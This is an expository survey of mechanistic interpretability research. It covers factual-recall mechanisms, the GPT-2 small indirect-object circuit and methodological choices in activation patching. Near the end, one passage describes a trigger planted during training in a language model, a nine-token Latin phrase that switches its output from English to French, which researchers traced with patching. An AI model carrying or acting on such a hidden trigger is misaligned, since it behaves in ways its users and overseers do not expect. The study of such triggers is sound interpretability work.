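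In the real model, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. The logits are measured relative to the average over the vocabulary, and the calculation leaves out several components that suppress the answer. Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution in turn. This always raised the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, but by very different amounts. For prompts about athletes' sports, removing the subject heads' contribution raised it by 17%, which lowers the typical probability from about 51% to 45%. Removing the MLPs' contribution raised it by 483%, which lowers the probability to about 2%. The MLPs make the model much more likely to name a sport, but they don't favour the right one.

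An experiment that swaps the subject but keeps the relation will mostly miss this kind of contribution. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the five strongest relation heads between prompts about different athletes, average performance did not drop. For prompts about countries, the logit difference fell slightly. Relation heads and MLPs supply about half of the answer's logit, but a map made by swapping the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower might show little effect at either.

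The percentages cover only direct effects on the logits, so they leave out the early MLPs that enrich the subject. The boundaries between head types are also somewhat arbitrary. Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if, on average, more than ten times as much of its contribution comes from the subject as from the relation, and a relation head if the ratio is reversed.

### Looking inside the lookup

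Both accounts rely on early MLPs to turn a name into facts. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan et al., 2023) tried to explain how these MLPs do this at the level of individual neurons. It studied 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football, and for whom Pythia-2.8b gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. The model has to combine the tokens of a name to do this task. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but we can't infer from this which sport someone called Michael Duncan would play.

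The Google DeepMind team first simplified the model. Head 16.20 reads from the last token of the athlete's name, and its weights together with the unembedding matrix form a linear classifier for the three sports. Replacing the later part of the model with this classifier reduced accuracy only from 100% to 98%. The classifier was already about 90% accurate when applied to the state after layer 6. The words before the name and attention from layer 2 onwards made little difference.

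The remaining lookup was quite simple. For two-token names, the first two layers roughly add vectors for the first name and surname. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then turn this sum into a state from which the sport can be read. The team wanted to know what happens inside these five MLPs.

The Google DeepMind team first hypothesised that many individual neurons recognise names in a single step. A neuron can act as an AND gate, responding only if the first name is "Michael" and the surname is "Jordan". If the hypothesis were right, the five MLPs should work independently of each other, but cutting the connections between them reduced performance. The same neurons should also matter for everything the model knows about Jordan, but across nine facts about him, the neurons that mattered for one fact generally had little relation to those that mattered for another.

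In a third test, they measured how strongly a neuron responds to a combination of names. Write $E$ for its average activation on names of a given kind:

$$\text{excess} = E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{Michael, other surname}) - E(\text{other first name, Jordan}) + E(\text{neither}).$$

The excess is zero if the neuron only adds up separate evidence from the two names, and positive if it acts as an AND gate. For neurons that feed head 16.20, their own nonlinearity accounted for only about 23% of the excess in the median case. Most of the combining had already happened in earlier layers.

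The second hypothesis, *hash and lookup*, divides the work into two stages. Early MLPs scramble each name into a vector unlike that of any similar name, and later MLPs map these vectors to sports. Scrambling would solve a real problem. If $f$ is any linear function of the summed name vectors, then

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan}).$$

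A neuron that reads the sum directly therefore can't respond to both real players without also responding to at least one of the two recombined names. The MLP outputs did break this linear structure, mostly by 60% to 70% of a complete break. But a probe's accuracy at reading the sport improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. This rules out the strict hypothesis that the early layers only scramble names, under which the probe should not be able to read the sport until the lookup stage. A looser version, in which the early layers scramble names while also retrieving some information about the sport, fits the evidence but is very hard to test.

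The team found one meaningful neuron, in layer 5. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, this neuron is more active for the baseball player about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with its average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so it contributes to the lookup but is far from the whole mechanism. It also responds to unrelated text, such as "External" in "External Links". The team concluded that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. Two years later, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear. It took the opposite approach, constructing MLPs that hold a given set of facts.

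### What is left of "the fact is here"?

Locating "the fact" has to mean locating the association between subject and answer. Most of what relation heads add to the logit for "Italy" would be the same if the prompt were about the Eiffel Tower, so it isn't knowledge about the Colosseum, even though the model can't answer without it. On the additive account, the prediction comes from several overlapping contributions and so has no single location, though the association might still have one.

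The athlete results are the best evidence that the association is located, at least roughly, at the last token of the name and in early MLPs. The classifier built from head 16.20 uses the same weights for all 1,500 names, so whatever links Michael Jordan in particular to basketball must already be in the state that the classifier reads. The simplified model produces a usable state with only token vectors and five MLPs. These results don't support naming one layer or a few neurons, because the five MLPs build on each other's outputs.

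Even this may not hold for every kind of fact. The name "iPod" is nearly enough by itself to identify "Apple", so a head could store that link without MLPs that combine tokens. Geva and colleagues' 150 heads may store many of these easier associations.

### Do other models recall facts in the same way?

The mechanism changes somewhat with model size. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found that relation heads often do favour the right answer. Head 26.6 promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while reading only from the relation words. When they blocked attention from those words to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for everyone, so information about the player had evidently travelled through the relation words. Knockout misses this route if it only blocks attention from the last position to the subject.

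Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tested Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on 26 types of facts. They added noise to the subject, the relation or both, then restored clean hidden states one at a time. The states that recovered information about the subject were mostly on the subject's tokens in layers 0 to 14 of 32, and those for the relation were on the relation's tokens in layers 0 to 10. When both were noisy, the effective states were at the last token from layer 15 onwards. The order of subject and relation in the prompt made little difference.

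They then swapped these groups of states between prompts and concluded that the subject states work like the input to a function and the relation states like the function itself. The pattern fits Geva and colleagues' account, but it would also fit an additive mechanism. In an additive mechanism, swapping the subject states would change what the subject heads promote while the relation heads kept promoting the same category, so the answer would change in the same way.

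The roles of MLPs and attention may differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLPs are key in GPT-based models, but that attention matters more than MLPs in Qwen-based ones. Park and Jo, however, found that MLPs dominated the early site in Qwen2.5-7B. Both results could be right if attention's larger role is in other steps, for example assembling the tokens of a name or carrying the answer to the last position. Attention does both in GPT-style models too, so comparing the total effects of attention and MLPs can't show where the association is stored.

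## Which attention heads find the indirect object in GPT-2 small?

GPT-2 small almost always prefers "Mary" to "John" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues point out that a simple procedure would be enough: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. They searched for attention heads that carry out these steps, working backwards from the output.

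The circuit has 26 heads (28 in some early versions of the abstract) in seven classes. Each head matters only at particular token positions, and the circuit contains 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs.

### Sentences with three names

To measure what a head contributes, the researchers made a closely matched version of each sentence without the information the task depends on. They replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Emma gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice, so there is no longer a single plausible answer. Every name, place and object in the templates is one token long, which keeps the positions aligned.

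These three-name sentences serve as the corrupted inputs for patching. Wang and colleagues also use them to remove a head, by replacing its output with its average output over such sentences. Ordinary indirect-object sentences would work less well for this because each one repeats a name, so the average would still contain the information that a name is repeated, though not which one. The researchers average within each template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

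### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching measures a head's total effect, including its effect through later heads. Suppose head 7.9 matters only because it changes what head 9.9 attends to. Patching either head would lower the logit difference, so the results wouldn't show which one writes the answer. Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* to separate a head's direct effect from its effect through later heads. It measures the effect of one *sender* head on a chosen *receiver*, which can be the final residual stream or an input to a later head.

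1. Run the model on the original sentence and on its three-name version, and cache the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again. Freeze every attention head at its cached output from the original sentence, except the sender, which gets its output from the three-name sentence. Recompute the MLPs and normalisation steps, and record the value that the receiver would now take.
3. Run the original sentence one last time. Set the receiver to the recorded value, recompute everything after it as usual, and measure the logit difference.

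Freezing the heads in step 2 isolates the direct effect, because the change in the sender can then reach the receiver only through the residual stream and MLPs, not through other heads. In step 3, the altered receiver affects later heads in the normal way. If the sender is 7.9 and the receiver is the part of 9.9 that controls its attention, the final number measures how much 7.9 affects the answer through that part of 9.9. Wang and colleagues average each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

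"Direct" here means that no other attention head lies on the path. A path through several MLPs still counts as direct, so the method cannot show what those MLPs do to the information.

### Heads that write the answer

Wang and colleagues first used the final residual stream at END as the receiver and tried every head as the sender. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

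Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend from END to the indirect object with an average weight of 0.59. The more they attend to a name, the more their output raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. This suggests that they copy whichever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues call them *Name Movers*.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tests the heads' copying separately from their attention. The test takes the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, computes what a head would write if it attended only to that name, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. The *copy score* is the share of cases in which the name is among the five highest-ranked tokens. All three Name Movers score above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

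Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues call *Negative Name Movers*, also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Reversing the sign of their output gives a copy score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. The circuit also includes eight *Backup Name Movers*, which matter mainly when researchers remove the regular Name Movers.

### Heads that steer the Name Movers

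The Name Movers would copy "John" as readily as "Mary", so something must direct their attention to "Mary". A head computes a *query* vector at its own position and compares it with a *key* vector from each position it can attend to. The better the two match, the more the head attends to that position. It then copies *value* vectors from the positions it attends to. Earlier heads could influence a Name Mover through any of these three inputs.

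Wang and colleagues concentrated on the queries. The values seem only to carry the name, and the keys at "Mary" probably contain little about the task because they come from early in the sentence, before any name is repeated.

Path patching into the Name Movers' queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. All four act at END, where they give an average attention weight of 0.51 to S2, the second "John". When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once along this route, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These heads therefore normally keep the Name Movers from attending to the subject, and Wang and colleagues call them *S-Inhibition heads*.

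### Heads that detect the repeated name

The S-Inhibition heads read values from S2, so the next search was for heads that change those values. It found four, with two different attention patterns.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. Wang and colleagues call them *Duplicate Token heads*. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to the word after the first one, here "went", as *induction heads* do. Earlier work had found that induction heads help a model continue repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" has just occurred again, an induction head attends to "B" and raises its logit.

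An induction head can find "B" only if the state at "B" records that "A" came before it. Wang and colleagues therefore used path patching to search for heads that affect the induction heads' keys at the word after S1. They found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend mostly to the previous token and which they call *Previous Token heads*.

These attention patterns also appear outside indirect-object sentences. The researchers tested the heads on random sequences of 100 tokens, each repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the strongest induction pattern, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to an earlier copy of the current token.

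The check is less informative about what the heads contribute to this task. An induction head that behaved as usual at the second "John" would help to predict "went". In this circuit, the S-Inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not determine how this happens, and they did not confirm from the weights that the Duplicate Token heads copy positions.

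Three other heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, contribute through the keys of the S-Inhibition heads. They have similar but more diffuse attention patterns, and the paper groups them with the Duplicate Token and Induction heads.

### The token signal and the position signal

The S-Inhibition heads could steer the Name Movers away from "John" by passing on the name itself, which Wang and colleagues call the *token signal*. The Name Movers would then attend less to "John" wherever it occurs. The heads could also pass on the position where the name first occurred, called the *position signal*, so that the Name Movers attend less to that position whatever name is there.

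In an ordinary sentence both signals point to the same name. The researchers separated them by running the model on altered sentences and copying the outputs of all four S-Inhibition heads into a run on the original. These are examples of the alterations:

- "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" keeps the position signal, since the repeated name is still the second one. The token signal now concerns Tom, who isn't in the original sentence.
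- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the token signal but inverts the position signal, which now points to the place where "Mary" stands in the original.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" inverts both signals.

Such changes together give every combination of the two signals. The table shows the average logit difference between the indirect object and the subject after patching.

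| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals inverted, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it originally preferred "Mary". The outputs of these four heads are therefore enough to reverse the choice. Wang and colleagues found that the two signals roughly add up:

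$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or inverted token signal. For an inverted position signal and an original token signal, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, compared with a measured −0.99. Position has more than twice the weight of the token.

The position signal comes from the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads did. Changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect, so the token signal must have another source, presumably the state at the second "John", which contains the name.

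The meaning of "position" here was less clear. Wang and colleagues expected the signal to be mainly the distance between the two mentions of the subject. It is not the first mention's absolute position, because adding words at the start of the sentence made almost no difference (3.56 logits before patching and 3.57 after).

Later work suggests that the signal is simpler and indicates whether the repeated name first occurred before or after "and". Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, approximated each activation as a sum of a few reusable directions, called features. Three features in layer 5 had a notable effect on the logit difference, and they seemed to respond to repeated names that had earlier stood just before or just after "and".

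Kissane and colleagues then tested the idea without using the features. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from sentences that had different names and extra words at the start and between the two mentions of the subject. The repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, where 0% is the logit difference with these outputs set to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", just 43% was preserved.

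The distance between the mentions is therefore not the main factor. Wang and colleagues could not have seen this from their experiment, because swapping "Mary" and "John" changes both the distance and which side of "and" each name is on. But given the 43%, "and" may not be the whole signal either.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) gives a plausible reason why induction heads are involved. In a sentence that begins "When John and Mary", "and" follows the first "John". An induction head at the second "John" attends to that word and can copy the information that it followed the name. Later heads can use this to retrieve the name after "and". If the sentence instead begins "When Mary and John went", the word after "John" is "went", so the same heads would copy information about "went".

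### One sentence through the circuit

The classes, roughly in the order in which they act, are:

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after S1 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | word after S1 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
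| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies |

For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the account runs as follows.

1. At "went", the Previous Token heads attend to the first "John" and record that this name came just before.
2. At the second "John", the Duplicate Token heads attend to the first "John". The Induction heads attend to "went", which they can find because of the record from step 1. The state at the second "John" now indicates that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred, in this case after "and".
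3. At the final "to", the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy both the name and the position signal.
4. The Name Movers, also at the final "to", compute their queries from a state that contains these signals. Their queries match the keys at "John" poorly, so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.
5. The Negative Name Movers attend to "Mary" as well and lower its logit, but by less than the Name Movers raised it.

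The model never has to move "Mary" until step 4. Everything before that concerns John, and it mostly passes on where his name is.

### Why two heads lower the right answer

Wang and colleagues speculated that the Negative Name Movers hedge the prediction, since a model that is very confident and wrong incurs a large loss. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it has one main role. When earlier components predict a token that has already occurred in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit.

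After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict another "love". Head 10.7 corrects this mistake by lowering the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. In an indirect-object sentence, earlier heads predict "Mary" by copying it from the text, so the same behaviour lowers the logit of the right answer.

McDougall and colleagues found evidence for this in the head's weights. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. In 84.7% of cases, the token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also gave the head a query representing the prediction of one token and compared it with keys for the whole vocabulary. The predicted token's key was the best match 95.7% of the time. These calculations use idealised inputs, and the attention result in particular doesn't fully describe the head in real text.

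They therefore also tested the explanation in the running model. To isolate copy suppression, they kept only the part of the head's output that came from the 5% of earlier tokens the model was predicting most strongly, and only where it lowered those tokens' logits. They then measured how much removing the rest shifted the model's predictions, using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The shift was 23.1% as large as the shift from removing the head's entire direct effect, so by this measure copy suppression explains 76.9% of what the head does. It doesn't explain how strongly the head suppresses a token in a given context.

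The hedging idea fits these results, since removing the direct effect of 10.7 changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues caution that this effect could be a by-product, and that the head may have formed in training to correct naive copying. In either case, 10.7 isn't specialised for indirect objects. It took the wider study to show why a head that works against the right answer on this task would be useful.

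### Sentences that repeat both names

If GPT-2 small relies on repetition to rule out the subject, repeating the indirect object should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives her the drink. The share of cases in which the model preferred the subject rose from 0.7% to 23.4%, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. Extra text alone doesn't explain these changes, because when the inserted sentence repeated the subject instead, the error rate was 0.4% and the logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64.

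The result supports the account, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit. It also shows that the account is incomplete. A model that discarded every repeated name would have none left and would have to guess, but GPT-2 small still preferred the correct name more than three quarters of the time.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on sentences that repeat both names. The average logit difference between the right name and the other name was 2.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 89% for the right name if only the two names compete. They repeated the path-patching search on these sentences and found the same 26 heads as in the original circuit, with ten added connections that carry information from the second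 mention of the indirect object.

The S-Inhibition heads respond differently to the second repetition. Head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", so it partly suppresses the right answer. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mostly to the second "John", which helps explain why the model usually succeeds. The model does better when the indirect object comes first, and Nainani and colleagues tentatively attribute this to head 2.2, which attends much more to whichever name comes first. They do not explain how the model decides which repeated name to suppress.

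The three-step procedure describes well what the heads achieve on the original templates. But the heads produce graded signals rather than applying a general rule that discards repeated names, and these signals usually favour the right name even when the rule would not single one out.

### What the heads leave unexplained

The largest gap in the analysis is the MLPs. Wang and colleagues searched only for attention heads and left every MLP running. Removing the first MLP reversed the model's preference, but removing any other single MLP had no large effect. Removing all the others together also reversed the preference, giving a logit difference of −1.1.

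The first MLP probably matters because later heads depend on its processed version of each token, which is why McDougall and colleagues treat its output as the model's effective embedding. The effect of removing the other eleven is harder to interpret, because this damages the model so broadly that it would probably disrupt many other tasks too. The result shows that the heads depend on the MLPs, but not whether the MLPs perform a step specific to indirect objects. MLPs may do more in GPT-Neo, a model of the same size. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda lists a suggestion from Arthur Conmy, one of the circuit's discoverers, to study this model, which he says does the task by combining MLPs.

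Wang and colleagues also could not explain why the S-Inhibition heads attend to S2, and they set aside the Name Movers' keys. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that the keys do sometimes matter. They studied the fewer than 1 in 100 sentences on which GPT-2 small ranks the subject above the indirect object. The 26 heads alone reproduced only 14% of these mistakes, and adding outputs of other heads at selected positions raised this to 75%. They then examined the 137 additional mistakes that the larger circuit reproduced.

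Giving the Name Movers' queries the altered signal that the S-Inhibition heads produce in the larger circuit was enough to reproduce 120 of the mistakes. Part of the alteration comes from the object in the sentence. Replacing a word such as "bone" with "snack" in the added heads' output restored the right answer in 107 cases, although the object should be irrelevant to who receives it. Replacing only the Name Movers' keys at the indirect object reproduced 35 of the mistakes. Wang and colleagues' focus on queries therefore holds up for typical sentences, and even most of these mistakes arise through the S-Inhibition heads, although those heads respond to more than the repetition of a name.

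### The same task in other models

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found the same sequence in GPT-2 Medium, where some heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads pass this information on, and mover heads copy the other name. Unlike in GPT-2 small, the negative head, 19.1, attends to the subject and lowers its logit, which helps the model choose the correct name.

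*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compared six models: the three smaller GPT-2 models, LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. It searched each model's state at S2 and END for small parts that carry the choice between the names. In GPT-2 Small, removing such a part at S2 alone reduced performance almost to chance, which fits a circuit that depends on what the S-Inhibition heads read there. In the other five models, removing the smallest such part at either position alone left performance well above chance, while removing both brought it close to chance. In those models, some of the information seems to reach END by a route that bypasses this part of the state at S2.

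Models with the same architecture can divide this task differently among their heads. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differ from each other only in their random training seed. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. The researchers looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, when copied from another sentence, reliably make the model give that sentence's answer. GPT-2 small needs three heads, and each of the other five needs two. With a stricter criterion, the five models also differ among themselves. These sets only have to carry the answer, so they are much smaller than Wang and colleagues' circuit, which includes the heads that work it out. The comparison still shows that a list of heads such as 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 describes one trained network and may not apply to others with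 the same architecture.

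## How should a patching experiment be set up?

Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject with noise, measured the probability of the right answer and restored ten layers at a time. Wang and colleagues replaced names with other names, measured the logit difference and patched single heads. Two studies of the same model can therefore locate a behaviour in different places just because the researchers set up the experiment differently. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared these choices on both tasks and three others, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. They copied clean states into a corrupted run in every experiment.

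### Noise or a similar word?

The alternative to noise is *symmetric token replacement*, which swaps the key tokens for similar ones, so the corrupted prompt is an ordinary prompt with a different answer. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall using 145 pairs of prompts selected from Meng and colleagues' data, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens, and each served as the clean prompt in one experiment and the corrupted prompt in another. GPT-2 XL gave the right answers an average probability of 49%.

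They then restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at the last subject token. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, close to where the original tracing had placed it. With swaps, the peak was barely visible, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the noise peak was 2 to 5 times as high as the swap peak.

For the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted S2, the second mention of the subject, in 500 sentences and restored one attention head of GPT-2 small at a time. They either swapped the name or added noise to its embedding. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the swap replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which changed the right answer from "Mary" to "John". Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the main heads do, so Zhang and Nanda could check whether each corruption left those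 heads working normally.

In clean sentences, the Name Mover heads, which copy the answer to the output, gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.58. A swap preserved this pattern, with the two names exchanging roles. With noise, the weights were 0.26 on the indirect object and 0.21 on the first mention of the subject. Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign that noise disrupts the heads' mechanism. But we would also expect a roughly even split if the model had no information about which name was repeated, so this is fairly weak evidence of a malfunction.

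A second test, which restores the values of the S-Inhibition heads, is more convincing. These heads steer the Name Movers away from the wrong name, so restoring them should recover the model's preference for the right one. Doing so brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04 with swaps, slightly above the clean level, but only to 0.49 with noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also corrupts other information reaching the Name Movers, which the S-Inhibition heads can't correct.

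Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful when the metric was probability or KL divergence. The head normally helps by attending from S2 to S1, but this attention pattern largely disappeared under noise. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly.

The results were even messier on a task in which GPT-2 small reads that a war lasted from 1745 to "17" and has to complete the second year with a number above 45. The swap replaces "45" with "01". Measuring probability, Zhang and Nanda found three helpful heads with swaps and seven with noise, but only two heads appeared in both sets. Earlier studies had identified all three of the heads found with swaps, using more sophisticated methods.

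They are concerned that models never encounter such noise in training and may process it abnormally. They describe their evidence for this as tentative, and they don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory or inflated. Noise doesn't always give the sharper peak. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, swaps gave peaks up to four times as sharp, and for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed.

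Noise can also remove more information than a swap, including the fact that the subject is a landmark. Some of the higher peak may therefore come from MLPs that detect what kind of thing the subject is. That detection would contribute to the answer but would not be part of the association with Paris.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model from 2025. Its developers had planted a trigger during training, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. The researchers replaced the phrase's embeddings with either noise or the embeddings of common English words such as "the" and "of", then restored the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time.

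At layers 7, 15 and 31, corrupting the prompt with noise and with English words gave results within about 3 percentage points of each other. At layer 3, restoring the clean state recovered 1% of the logit difference with noise and 47% with English words. Kulumba and colleagues explain that attention heads in the next few layers still have to combine information from the whole phrase, and noise gives them no coherent information to combine. In 6 of 10 test cases, noise also made the model produce degenerate text, such as repeated characters or HTML tags. The comparison used only 30 prompts, but it suggests that the choice of corruption matters most for early layers, where the model is still processing the corrupted tokens.

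*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of corrupting repeated amino acid sequences in protein models and concluded that the choice affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it revealed. The circuits found by swapping in similar amino acids were largely contained in those found by the other methods, as we would expect if similar substitutes leave more of the unrelated processing unchanged.

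Small changes are also preferable for a mathematical reason. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's indirect effect includes *interaction effects*, which depend on the states of other components. It proves that interaction effects grow with the distance between the component's clean and patched activations. These effects are negligible if the model is close to linear between the two activations. If noise moves activations further than a swap does, more of the measured effect will come from interactions.

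Swaps keep the corrupted prompt ordinary text, but the patched run is still unnatural because it inserts a state from one prompt into a run on another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce states outside the model's normal range. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, checks for this by comparing each patched activation with the mean and spread of that component's activations in ordinary runs. It flags an unusual activation if its effect is also large. An important component would also have a large effect, so a flag is a reason to examine the result more closely but does not invalidate it.

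### When there is no matching swap

A state copied from the fifth token of one prompt has to go into the corresponding position in the other, so the two prompts need the same number of tokens. That number depends on the model's tokeniser as well as the number of words. Requiring equal lengths can exclude many natural comparisons.

Garg and Beck (2026) had this problem in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, which studies how five models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B, recover from damaged prompts. They deleted, replaced or misspelled words, or inserted irrelevant sentences, but could use patching only for the replacements and misspellings. Their maps therefore can't show how the models recover from missing or added text. The models also often answered correctly despite the damage, which leaves little for a patch to restore, so researchers should check the corrupted run before patching.

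Alignment is easier in artificial tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives Pythia models a sequence of five tokens that reappears later in the prompt. It corrupts the prompt by replacing the second copy with five other tokens from the same frequency band, which keeps the length the same.

Noise avoids the problem because it never changes the number of tokens. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) applied noise to the whole text of an analyst's presentation to trace how the presentation influences a model's numerical estimate. It would be hard to write a second presentation that matches the first token by token. The paper used the usual noise strength of three standard deviations and averaged over ten random draws.

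Averaging over several noise draws helps because one draw may destroy more information than another. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used a single draw for each fact in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* and list this as a limitation. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with noise only slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used, the model may still produce the right answer.

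Changing the model instead of the prompt also keeps the positions aligned. *Weight Patching* (2026) copies activations from a specialised model into its base model while both process the same input. This shows where the effects of the specialisation appear, not how either model uses a particular word in the prompt.

### Probability, logit difference or KL divergence?

Zhang and Nanda compared probability and the logit difference with a third metric, which uses KL divergence to compare the whole output distribution with the clean one:

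$$\text{effect} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{corrupted}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}}).$$

This is positive if the patch brings the distribution closer to the clean one.

Probability can miss components that lower the right answer's score. Zhang and Nanda failed to detect head 11.10, a Negative Name Mover, when they combined probability with swaps at S2. In the corrupted run, the original answer "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. The mean was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so a negative head needed an effect below

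$$0.003 - 2 \times 0.015 = -0.027.$$

The average probability of "Mary" was only 3%, and a probability can't fall below zero, so the lowest possible effect was −0.03. A head had to reduce the average to less than 0.3% to be detected. Head 11.10 missed this threshold even though it removed nearly three quarters of the remaining probability, reducing it to about 0.8% (an effect of −0.022).

Unlike probability, the logit difference has no lower bound, and it detected the head. The probability metric also detected the head when the corruption was noise, which left the answer with a probability of 0.13. Replacing all three names with unrelated ones reduced the answer's probability to 0.0005. The probability metric then missed both Negative Name Movers, while the logit difference could still find them.

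Probability also depends exponentially on the logits. Raising one token's logit by 2 multiplies its odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.2% to about 1.5% and a probability of 50% to 88%. Heimersheim and Nanda show this effect in GPT-2 medium, where a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 appears as a jump in probability. A sharp peak in probability may therefore only mark the point where several contributions together make the answer the most likely token.

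The metric greatly affects the factual-recall results. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token in GPT-2 XL, again five layers at a time. They summed the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token looks much more important when effects are measured by probability than by logit difference. With noise and the logit difference, the middle subject tokens have a larger total effect than the last one. This weakens the case for a single decisive token but doesn't overturn the original tracing result. The totals include the first few layers, where MLPs have large effects in GPT-2 on any task, so the ratios don't show how concentrated the effects are in the middle layers.

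Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. A component that contributes one logit changes this metric by about the same amount whatever the other components do. The metric also ignores components that raise the logits of both answers equally. In the indirect-object task, for example, a head that promotes all names equally does not help to choose between "Mary" and "John".

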